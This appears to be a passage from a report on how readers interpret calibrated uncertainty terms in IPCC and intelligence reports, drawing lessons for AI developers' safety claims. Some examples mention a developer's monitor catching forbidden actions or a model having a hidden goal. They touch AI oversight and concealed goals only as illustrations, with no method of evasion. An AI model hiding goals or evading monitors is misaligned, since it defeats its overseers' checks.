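The combined range is narrower than most of the separate ones. If two independent lines of evidence each make a value below 2°C improbable, together they make it more improbable. A value that one line makes improbable stays improbable even if another line can't rule it out. The authors chose to apply these principles by judgement rather than by formal statistical calculation, and rounded to the nearest half degree. They did not count the sensitivities of individual climate models as a fifth line of evidence, because the models had already contributed to the other four.

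The authors set the lower end of the "very likely" range at 2°C, which had broad support. The upper end was harder to set because only the emergent constraints gave a limit as low as 5°C. That method is fairly new, and the studies that use it reuse some of the information in the other lines of evidence. The authors therefore left it out as a check, and a statistical combination of the other three lines also gave a limit close to 5°C.

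They had less direct evidence for the "likely" range, so they placed each end about halfway between the best estimate of 3 and the same end of the "very likely" range of 2 to 5, which gave 2.5 to 4.

Finally, they assigned high confidence to the best estimate of 3°C, the "likely" range and the lower end of the "very likely" range, 2°C. They had only medium confidence in the upper end, 5°C, because they could not rule out a higher sensitivity. In the published summary, Allan and colleagues rate the two ends separately, so an official planning for the worst case can see that the estimate of a 5% chance of exceeding the range is less secure than the estimate of a 5% chance of falling below it.

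The chapter's stronger statement, that the sensitivity is "virtually certain" to be above 1.5°C, does not appear in that paragraph of the summary. The IPCC's introductory chapter, *AR6 WGI Chapter 01*, had used the finding as its example of calibrated language, and the list of corrections to that chapter includes replacing the example with the approved wording.

The IPCC calls the chapter section that sets out all this reasoning a **traceable account**. Authors must write one for every key finding, describing the evidence, the agreement and how they weighed them. The summary gives the section numbers next to each finding so that readers can look it up. Readers who look up this finding can see that the authors got the "likely" range by splitting a difference, which they could not have learned from the words "high confidence" alone, and can argue with that choice if they find it unreasonable.

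### How the scheme changed between 2001 and 2021

In the IPCC's first two reports, teams largely chose their own ways of describing uncertainty. The third report, in 2001, was the first with shared guidance. That guidance defined confidence as a probability, so "very high confidence" meant 95% or more and "medium confidence" meant 33–67%. Working Group II adopted this scale, Working Group I used its own likelihood scale, and Working Group III used neither.

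The guidance for the fourth report, in 2007, included numerical scales for both confidence and likelihood. "Very high confidence" now meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. Authors were supposed to use confidence for their judgement of whether a statement or model was correct, and likelihood for the probability of an outcome. In practice, Working Group I mostly used likelihood and Working Group II mostly used confidence. In one passage, Working Group II called it "likely" that human-caused warming had had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems, then reported almost the same conclusion with "high confidence". Working Group III rated only evidence and agreement, because it thought the research it covered didn't suit the numerical scales.

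After the IPCC's fourth report brought it both praise and scandal, the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) made six recommendations on evidence and uncertainty. The council was particularly critical of Working Group II, which, according to the trade publication Footprint News, it found had attached "high confidence" to some statements "for which there was little evidence". It also found that authors had been able to claim high confidence by making statements too vague to refute. To take an invented example, the claim that climate change will affect farming in some regions is hard to prove wrong, so authors could hold it with very high confidence even though it gives farmers no useful information.

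According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the council wanted all three groups to rate evidence and agreement in their summaries for policymakers. Mastrandrea and colleagues made those ratings the first step for everyone and removed the numbers from the confidence scale. They also asked authors to avoid findings so general that they lose their substance, but gave no test for identifying them. A confidence scale can't solve that problem by itself, because the easiest way for authors to raise their confidence in a claim is to weaken it.

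The IPCC decided not to revise the guidance before its sixth report, so that readers could compare that report with the fifth. It already had some evidence that authors were applying the guidance unevenly.

### How IPCC authors interpret the terms

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who were writing for the IPCC in 2018. Of those they emailed, 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Physical scientists were the most likely to call themselves familiar or very familiar with the guidance (87%, compared with 64% of social scientists and engineers). Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so their percentages are rough.

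The researchers then gave the authors seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement and asked for a confidence level, with the option to answer that they would not use a confidence statement. Authors gave higher levels when evidence and agreement were stronger, as they should, and paid somewhat more attention to evidence. The guidance says not to use a confidence statement for the weakest combination, with little evidence and low agreement, but only 12% chose that option and the other 88% assigned a level. Perhaps some did so because they thought a survey about confidence levels required one, but 88% is high for such a simple rule.

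In one part of the survey, authors saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high and with medium confidence, and wrote down the range of probability they thought each phrase represented. They did this for the phrase alone and for a sentence from an IPCC report, making eight answers in all. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it lay anywhere inside the official range, so 70–80% for "likely" would have counted.

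| Phrase | Official range | Answers inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Among authors who worked in a single discipline, 29% got none of the eight right and 5% got them all. Those who worked in several disciplines did somewhat better. The respondents were writing IPCC reports or were about to, but many may have been new to the job, and the survey took place early in the work on the sixth report.

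When the phrase included "medium confidence", the authors moved both ends of their ranges towards 50%. They let confidence change the probability, which the guidance tells them not to do. There is some sense in this, because if a model gives a probability of 80% and you only half trust the model, your own estimate should probably be less extreme. But readers can't tell whether the IPCC's authors have already made this adjustment. If a model indicates "very likely", and cautious authors lower it to "likely" and then add "medium confidence", a reader who reduces the probability again has allowed for the same doubt twice. For the fourth report, one team lowered its likelihood terms to allow for weaknesses in the models but did not specify by how much.

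*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) found similar disagreements in interviews with 14 people who had worked on the 2019 special reports on land and on the oceans and ice. Most of them thought a likelihood term gives the result of a particular model or statistical analysis, while confidence is the authors' judgment of whether to believe it. One author treated the terms as interchangeable, saying that "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust. Some authors wanted a confidence level next to each likelihood term, while others thought the combination would confuse everyone.

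They also disagreed about what confidence means. Most saw it as following almost by formula from the ratings for evidence and agreement. Two thought it added something personal, and one of them said that rating the evidence is a comment on the literature, but giving a confidence level means "owning" the assessment. Janzwood doubts this distinction, because authors already use their own judgement when they decide what counts as enough or good evidence.

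Some of the inconsistency arose because authors were short of time, and some teams wrote their text first and added the uncertainty terms near the end. Authors also found it hard to stop using "likely" in its everyday sense. One team lowered its rating for projections of glaciers because the models were fairly simple, but an author admitted that they hadn't done this consistently. Almost all the interviewees supported the scheme. They mostly wanted clearer instructions, practice with examples from their own fields and someone to check the final text. Only two of the 14 had worked on a Working Group I report, so the study can't show how physical scientists think about the scales.

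### What reaches the summary

Janzwood also counted the calibrated terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019. The summaries for policymakers in the two 2019 reports had about 11 per page, compared with an average of 4.3 in the fourth assessment report. Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the 2018 summary, on warming of 1.5°C, and 94% and 99% in the two from 2019. Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but made up at most 1.5% of the terms in each summary. Policymakers who read "medium confidence" could therefore rarely tell whether the evidence was limited or the experts disagreed.

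The working groups' habits persisted even in reports whose authors came from different groups. In the 2018 report, 71% of likelihood terms were in a single chapter, which 42% of the report's authors with Working Group I experience had worked on. This imbalance is partly appropriate, because physicists run models that produce probabilities, whereas researchers who study institutions or behaviour seldom have a number to report. Some of the social scientists and engineers in the survey by Kause and colleagues felt that the scheme had been designed for evidence from other fields, and one asked how likely it is that mainstream economics "is right about things".

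Low-confidence findings were also fairly common in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments might reasonably ask why they were hearing about something the scientists weren't sure of. Each omission makes sense, but together they make the summaries a biased sample of the findings. A minister who reads only the summary sees one "high confidence" finding after another and could easily conclude that climate science has fewer open questions than it does.

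When teams write the summary, they may also combine two claims from a chapter, each with its own term, into one broader claim with a single new term. Authors said this was common practice. It makes the traceable account more important, because the new term may not appear anywhere in the chapter.

Governments also argue over the wording. O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022) describes the 2021 meeting where they approved the summary of the physical science. Saudi Arabia's delegate repeatedly challenged the calibrated language and objected to "unequivocally". The word stayed in after delegates agreed to name the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". The delegate also argued that "more than 50%" corresponds to "likely", not "very likely". But the 50% referred to the share of the change caused by greenhouse gases, and "very likely" to how sure the scientists were of that. Germany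 pushed for stronger wording, asking why a finding was only "virtually certain" when it could be a statement of fact.

O'Reilly thinks authors have added more confidence terms partly because they expect such challenges. She considers some of the objections cynical attempts to slow the meeting down. Even so, the delegates had to argue about published definitions, and the scientists could answer them by pointing to the evidence, which is harder to do with a phrase like "we understand".

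These studies show how IPCC authors choose and interpret the words, but none checked whether findings marked "likely" or "very likely" come true as often as they should. A larger body of experiments has examined how members of the public read the same words.

### How intelligence agencies and doctors do it

Intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have also had to choose between grading the likelihood of an outcome and grading the evidence for it. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for intelligence analysts' reports. British analysts use a "probability yardstick". Many medical organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) when they review research on treatments.

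| Scheme | Meaning of "likely" | Other probability terms | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | Overlapping ranges | Evidence and agreement, combined into five confidence levels |
| ICD 203 (US) | 55–80% | Seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%) | A separate confidence level, which analysts may not put in the same sentence as a likelihood term |
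| Probability yardstick (UK) | about 55–75% | Seven bands with small gaps between them, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% or more) | A separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence |
| GRADE | Not defined | None | Four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low |

An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" to an American or British intelligence analyst, but falls short of "likely" on the IPCC's scale. An official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale each one uses. The American rule against combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence directly addresses the confusion that Kause and colleagues measured, although a reader could still blend the two across separate sentences.

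GRADE has no word for probability because reviewers estimate the size of a treatment's effect in numbers, then rate how certain they are of the estimate. They can be highly certain that a drug has no effect. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from studies that only observe patients usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in how the studies were run, conflicting results, evidence about the wrong patients or outcomes, too little data, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it for a few other reasons, such as a very large effect. They don't rate agreement among experts separately. Reviewers are expected to explain each change, so when two of them reach different ratings, they can find the step where they disagreed.

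## How readers misread probability words

Experiments on how the public reads the IPCC's likelihood terms go back to 2009 and cover many thousands of people. Most find regressive readings, meaning that people take a word as closer to 50% than its author meant. Printing the numbers next to the word helps a good deal, but putting them in a table on another page hardly helps. A word like "unlikely" can also affect what readers believe about the evidence and how far scientists agree. Much less is known about how people read confidence levels, which AI developers would probably need more often than likelihood terms.

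### Thirteen sentences about the climate

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as the statement that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. After each sentence, they used a slider to mark the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

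The researchers compared four groups. The first saw only the words. The second also saw the IPCC's table of definitions and could reopen it at any time. The third saw the official range printed inside each sentence. The fourth saw a narrower range, which was five points wide for "very likely" and ten for "likely".

| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
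|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, participants assigned the same median probability to "unlikely" and "very unlikely". About 64% of these participants also put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, for instance by giving "likely" a higher probability than "very likely". The share was 50% when the sentence included numbers.

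The median interpretation of "very likely" seems reasonable, but the responses varied widely, and a quarter of the participants took the term to mean less than 70%. Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the IPCC's authors ever meant a figure that low.

The table of definitions made little difference. Only 3% of people who saw just the words, and 6% of those who also had the table, gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the official one. This test is strict, since an answer of 85–95% would fail it. On an easier test, which looked only at people's best estimates, printing numbers in the sentence cut the share outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

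People who saw the tighter ranges also gave narrower ranges of their own, 11 points wide for "very likely" compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors who can be more precise than the standard term should print a narrower range beside it. For example, one finding could be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)".

### What a regressive reading does to an expected loss

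Suppose a report says that a sea wall will "very likely" fail in the next big storm, and that the flood would cost £100 million. The authors mean 95%, so the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the cost) is £95 million. A reader who takes "very likely" as 70% will calculate £70 million. That reader would decide against spending £80 million on a wall that is sure to hold, even though the authors' figure justifies building it.

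Now suppose the report says that the existing wall will "very likely" hold. If the authors again mean 95%, there is a 5% chance of failure and the expected loss is £5 million. The reader thinks there is a 30% chance of failure and expects to lose £30 million. The reader misjudges the probability by 25 points in both cases, but this lowers the expected loss by about a quarter in the first case and multiplies it by six in the second.

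Regressive readers therefore worry too little about warnings and too much about reassurances. AI developers' statements about their safeguards are mostly reassurances. A regulator who hears that a monitor will "very likely" catch a forbidden action, and takes that to mean 70%, will expect it to miss 30% of such actions when the developer meant 5%. This mistake is at least a cautious one, and it may do some good if developers tend to be overconfident. But if "likely" and "very likely" sound much the same to the regulator, they will also struggle to tell an excellent monitor from a mediocre one.

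### Larger surveys in the United States and abroad

University volunteers might not be typical readers, so Budescu's team surveyed the wider American public in 2012. The results, summarised in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), were worse. Among people who saw the words alone, 21% of best estimates fell inside the official ranges, compared with 19% for people who had the table and 30% for people who saw numbers in the sentence. On average, respondents took "likely" to mean 54%, only ten points higher than "unlikely" at 44%.

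In this survey, people's readings also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. The first experiment had given only weak evidence of this. Participants who were more concerned about the environment tended to give a higher figure for "very likely", but there was no consistent pattern for the other terms. People who doubt that heat waves are increasing may read a probability word as closer to their own, lower estimate, perhaps without noticing. Including numbers in the sentence helped respondents whatever their politics.

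A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the translation table available, as it is to readers of the real reports, or with the numerical range beside each term (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

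When the sentence included numbers, the share of best estimates that matched the guidelines rose from about 27% to about 40%. The gain was largest for the extreme terms, from 19% to about 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". For "likely" and "unlikely", the share rose from about 37% to 48% and 43%, respectively. Wintle and colleagues report that people in the first group clicked on the link to their table only one time in eight.

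About 60% of answers were outside the official range even when the range was printed in the sentence. Budescu's team attributed this to several causes, including the vagueness of the words and people's prior beliefs. Some people may also have given their own opinion of the event, although the researchers asked what the authors meant. The notation may be partly to blame too, because "greater than 90%" gives only one end of the range. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave less regressive readings when they saw both ends, such as "66–100%" instead of "greater than 66%". Authors could easily include both ends.

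### Where to print the numbers, and what range to give each word

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203, the scale that American intelligence analysts use. They took eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. The 924 participants were members of the public who had signed up to hear about a larger research project, and just over half were Australian.

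The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) of the 19 they cover together (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
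| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range in a pop-up when the mouse was over them | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the participants with a link clicked on it, and those who did looked at the table for about two of the eight sentences. Fewer than half of those with the pop-up said they had used it, even though the instructions pointed it out. Even among people who had used these aids, the overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up. A developer that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore assume most readers will never see the definitions.

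No group saw numbers without words, so the experiment can't show whether the words added anything to the numbers. People who were better with numbers matched the official ranges more closely, but education made no detectable difference. Political orientation affected people's best estimates in the American climate survey but not in this experiment, possibly because few participants had strong political feelings about these forecasts.

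The scores are much higher than in the climate studies, even for words alone, partly because the two scales define the same words differently. Reading "very likely" as 85% fits the American intelligence scale, where it means 80–95%, but not the IPCC's, where it means at least 90%. Participants in this study read "likely" as about 73–75% on average, which is in the upper part of the American range of 55–80%, so their reading wasn't regressive by that scale. At the extremes they still leaned towards 50%, though less than in the climate studies.

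Some apparent misreading is therefore the fault of whoever set the ranges. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from how people already use the words. For the climate version, they asked Americans what each term meant in daily life and set the boundaries where agreement was greatest. Budescu reports that the new definitions matched about 40% of the answers from British and Australian participants, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

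Budescu considers the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow. A wider range is more likely to match what readers think the word means, but it gives them less information. If "very likely" started at 80%, authors who were 95% sure would need another word or a number to say so. The numerical ranges in brackets avoid this problem because authors can make them as narrow as the evidence allows.

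### What "unlikely" suggests besides a low probability

In *Never Say “Not”*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed data from the first Illinois experiment and found that participants did not treat "very unlikely" as the mirror image of "very likely". Among participants who saw only words, the average reading of "very likely" was 81%, while the average reading of "very unlikely" was 35% rather than the mirror-image 19%. Participants also disagreed more about what "very unlikely" meant. Including numbers in the sentence reduced the asymmetry, and with the tighter ranges the averages were 86% for "very likely" and about 22% for "very unlikely".

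The wording of the sentences may explain part of this. The researchers had too few negative examples, so they rewrote four of the IPCC's statements. One became a statement that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of the readings of "very unlikely" had an upper limit above 80%, which suggests that some people lost track of the sentence's meaning. Smithson and colleagues warn that double negatives may account for much of the effect. Wintle and colleagues used different sentences and also found more disagreement about negative terms, but no extra pull towards 50%. The finding that people disagree more about "unlikely" than about "likely" is therefore better supported than the finding of an extra pull towards 50%.

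Even when people attach the right probability to "unlikely", the word can mislead them in other ways. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, that compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "there is a small possibility". Participants took both kinds of phrase to mean a probability of around 15–25%, so the perceived probabilities explain little of any other difference in how people responded.

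In the first task of one experiment, 481 people in the UK finished a sentence saying either that a flood was unlikely or that there was a small possibility of one, "because…". Of those who saw "unlikely", 97% chose a reason against a flood, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". "Unlikely" directs attention to why an event won't happen, which is unhelpful if the author wants people to prepare for it.

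The participants also imagined a television discussion in which one climate scientist commented on the likelihood of a 3°C temperature rise. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought this person disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it.

Participants then looked at a graph showing how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, and chose an amount to complete a sentence. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that none of the models had predicted, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". Most participants (86%) answered three questions about the graph correctly, and these people chose such extreme amounts just as often as the rest. They understood the graph but took "unlikely" to mean something that no model had predicted. An official might similarly think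 that an "unlikely" outcome with a probability of 20% almost never happens.

Another experiment described the same forecast from the IPCC in four ways and asked about 800 people how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it:

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists expected to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3°C | 59 |
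| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3°C | 62 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 |

The version with only numbers did about as well as the positive phrase. Rewording the sentence to say what was "likely" did not help, at least when it still contained a "not". The wording here affected what people thought of the science, but the four groups were about equally worried about climate change.

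The answers may partly reflect what people already believed. People who expect strong warming might think most scientists would object to calling 3°C "unlikely". The last experiment, with 873 people, fits this explanation. The gap in perceived agreement was large for a temperature forecast based on low emissions, which predicted less warming than participants expected. It disappeared for a forecast based on high emissions. For winter rainfall in the UK, the wording changed only how concerned people were. "Unlikely" therefore doesn't always suggest disagreement, but it can when it seems to play down something readers expect to happen.

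Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for outcomes that readers should take seriously, and consider "unlikely" fine for claims that readers can safely disregard. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich gives the example of a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, which communities can't safely ignore. For the same reason, a developer with evidence of a 20% chance that its monitor would miss an attack should probably avoid calling a miss "unlikely".

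### When the words are translated

The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so translation can add further errors. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) found in *Lost in translation?* that the Chinese term for "unlikely" in the 2007 report literally meant "impossible", and that 51% of the Chinese students they tested took it as a probability of zero. The researchers used a better translation for the rest of their analysis.

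Researchers asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong to give a number for each of the IPCC's seven terms, shown without a surrounding sentence. They then repeated the study with people in a park in each country. In both Chinese groups, the median reading was 70% for "very likely" and only 50% for "likely". A Chinese reader could easily think that a finding the IPCC calls "likely", meaning at least 66% probable, has only an even chance of being true.

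The British participants did better than the Chinese, but most still put the terms in the wrong order. Among students, 37% in London ordered all seven correctly, compared with 6% in Shandong. Among parkgoers, 20% of the British and 9% of the Chinese did. But the British parkgoers did worse than the Chinese at the very low end of the scale. The researchers overheard one British parkgoer decide to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

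These groups came from one city in each country and were not random samples, so the exact figures may not hold for either country's population. But the 2014 multinational study also found differences between languages, and they shrank when the sentence included the numbers. Including numbers would be useful in documents like the International AI Safety Report, because translators would be less likely to get "10–33%" wrong than to mistake "unlikely" for "impossible".

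### Confidence levels have had much less testing

Few experiments have tested how readers interpret confidence levels such as Anthropic's "moderate confidence". The most direct evidence comes from Kause and colleagues, who surveyed IPCC authors rather than members of the public. When these IPCC authors saw "medium confidence", their estimates moved towards 50%, and their ranges were about three percentage points wider than for "high confidence". Kause and colleagues call for research on how the public perceives the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales.

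Readers' understanding of confidence levels is also harder to test. Researchers can check a reader's interpretation of "very likely" against the IPCC's published range, but "medium confidence" has no corresponding number. Researchers could still test whether readers rank the five levels correctly, and whether readers would want more evidence before acting on a medium-confidence finding than on a high-confidence one. They could also ask whether readers attribute a "medium" rating to limited evidence or to disagreement among experts.

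The experiments by Juanchich and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Participants inferred how strong the evidence was and how much scientists agreed from a likelihood term alone. In an experiment with newspaper headlines about rising temperatures in Australia, people thought that fewer scientists would agree with an "unlikely" forecast than with one that gave "a small possibility", and that the evidence for it was weaker. The headlines mentioned neither scientific agreement nor the strength of the evidence. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference in perceived agreement was small and the difference in perceived evidence was not statistically significant.

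Readers can therefore infer confidence from a likelihood term, just as the IPCC authors inferred likelihood from a confidence level. If a developer writes that its model is "unlikely" to have a hidden goal, some readers may conclude that the company's researchers disagree about it or have hardly looked for one. The developer could reduce this risk by describing the evidence in the same sentence, for example "an audit with three independent methods found no hidden goal", though nobody seems to have tested whether that works.

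### From climate forecasts to claims about AI models

Putting numbers in the sentence would probably also help readers interpret statements about AI, such as "this monitor will very likely catch the next attempt". Readers' estimates matched the official ranges better with numbers in both climate science and intelligence analysis, on two different scales and in 17 languages. The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. When the sentence included numbers, the share of best estimates in the official range varied from 30% to 82% across these studies, depending on the scale and on who took part.

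The experiments measure whether a reader gets the number the author intended, not whether the author was right or what the reader would do next. Participants usually read single sentences on a screen and had nothing at stake. An official reading a developer's report might have an adviser to ask, more time and a reason to care, but might also have to read a long report to a short deadline.

A more basic difficulty is that a clear number can be attached to a vague claim. Budescu and colleagues noticed a version of this in 2009, when participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. The sentences differed in other ways too, but the researchers suspected that the vagueness of the first event affected how people read the word. They advised authors to define an event before attaching a probability to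 it.

Claims of understanding are much vaguer than that. Suppose a developer writes, "We are 95% sure that we understand why the model refuses dangerous requests." One reader might think the model refuses 95% of such requests. Another might think the explanation covers 95% of the model's refusals. A third might correctly think there is a 95% chance the explanation is right, but still not know whether "understand" means that the developer can predict refusals or only switch them off. These experiments would not detect the differences, because all three readers would type "95" and the researchers would mark them correct.

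Researchers studying how readers interpret such a claim would have to ask about more than the probability. They could show people the developer's sentence and ask how many of 100 newly invented jailbreaks they expect the model to refuse, whether the developer changed anything inside the model or only observed it, and what result would prove the explanation wrong. They could then compare the answers with what the developer had tested. They could also vary the verb and the number separately to see whether "95%" or "understand" misleads readers more.

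## What is known about officials, analysts and trust

Unlike the volunteers in most reader experiments, officials often know the subject, have positions to defend and can ask advisers for help. The few researchers who have tested officials directly worked mainly on climate negotiation and intelligence. Climate negotiators stayed closer to their own earlier beliefs than to a forecast they had just seen. Data from a forecasting tournament indicate that a scale of seven probability terms loses little accuracy, whereas three confidence levels lose much more. Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them. In experiments with the public, a numerical range reduced trust very little, but a vague admission of uncertainty or a "low quality" label reduced it more.

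### Climate negotiators and a forecast

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference for *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017). They came from more than 100 countries, and over half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. Each gave the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries carried out their pledges. The interviewers then described one emissions path, showed what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the same four probabilities under that path.

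About 19% of the policymakers gave second answers that almost matched the models' forecast, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. On average, the policymakers' second answers were closer to their first answers than to the forecast. Many also struggled with the task. Only 18% gave first answers that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest.

All the policymakers saw a box showing the average forecast and the range that covered 90% of the models. Some also saw a dot for each model outside that range, and others saw a dot for every model. Those who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecast, except in their answers about warming above 4°C. They did not find this version more credible than the others.

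The researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had prepared for months to play national delegates in a simulated negotiation. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but moved further towards the forecast, and the format made no significant difference. Testing only students would have missed the one change that helped the policymakers.

The difference has several possible explanations, which the study can't separate. The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than the students were. Negotiators ended up further from the forecast than other policymakers, perhaps because they didn't want to depart from their country's position. Some people may also have doubted that emissions would follow the path described and allowed for that in their answers, although the interviewers had asked them not to.

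Bosetti and colleagues consider it rational for anyone without special expertise to adopt the forecast unchanged. That seems slightly too strict, because climate models share assumptions and the true uncertainty may be wider than the spread between them. A cautious policymaker could reasonably have given a wider range. But such caution wouldn't explain why people's answers stayed so close to their original ones.

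Legislators will probably also combine an AI developer's figure with what they already think of the industry. Suppose one legislator thinks a safeguard has a 30% chance of working and another thinks it has a 90% chance. Both read the developer's estimate of 95%, understand it, and move a third of the way towards it, ending up at about 52% and 92%. Clearer wording would not remove this disagreement, although showing the individual test results might reduce it.

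### Intelligence analysts and their official scales

Intelligence agencies have more experience than most organisations in writing about uncertainty for officials. Dhami and Mandel (2020) recount in *Communicating probability in intelligence analysis* that the agencies adopted policies for communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war. Nearly all chose a fixed list of terms, each with a numerical range.

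The agencies chose those ranges themselves, whereas Ho and colleagues derived theirs from how people use the words. Besides the climate scale described earlier, they built one for intelligence work and tested it with analysts of varying experience. Analysts understood each other better with this scale than with the official ones, which suggests that even people who use such terms professionally keep some of their everyday meanings. The approach works only if people already use a word in roughly the same way, so it would be harder to apply to "encodes", which interpretability researchers use for quite different kinds of finding.

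Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, checked whether Wintle and colleagues had judged readers of the American intelligence scale too harshly. Wintle and colleagues had scored readers by the overlap between their range for a term and the official one. "Very likely" officially means 80–95%, so a reader who took it to mean 85–90% would score only 33%, despite having understood it well. Mandel and Irwin called the measure "unduly punitive", but when they analysed the data again, they got much the same results for the different formats. This strengthens the original conclusion that the agencies' current methods do not get readers and writers to attach the same meaning to the terms.

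### How much accuracy a few categories lose

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of succeeding. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then ask how much information an author loses by using a word instead of a number, even when readers know exactly which range the word covers.

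The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the category it fell into, and calculated how much worse the forecasts became.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the events a forecaster rates at 90% happen 90% of the time, those forecasts average 0.09. On the official American scale, 90% falls under "very likely" (80–95%), and rounding it to the midpoint of 87.5% makes the average score 0.7% worse. With three equal categories,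 the forecast becomes 83.3% and the score is 5% worse. With only two, "probably" and "probably not", it becomes 75% and the score is 25% worse.

In the tournament the average losses were:

| Forecasters | Official seven-term scale | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
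| The best 2% ("superforecasters") | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentage losses for superforecasters are so large partly because their original scores were very good, meaning close to zero, so even a small error is a large fraction of the score. Their median losses were lower, at 55% for three categories and 142% for two. Still, coarse categories did the most damage to the most accurate forecasts.

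Friedman and colleagues stress that even the official scale loses accuracy, but for most forecasters the loss was so small that a seven-term scale looks adequate. The case against a three-level scale is much stronger, and a developer uses such a scale if it calls its confidence "low", "moderate" or "high".

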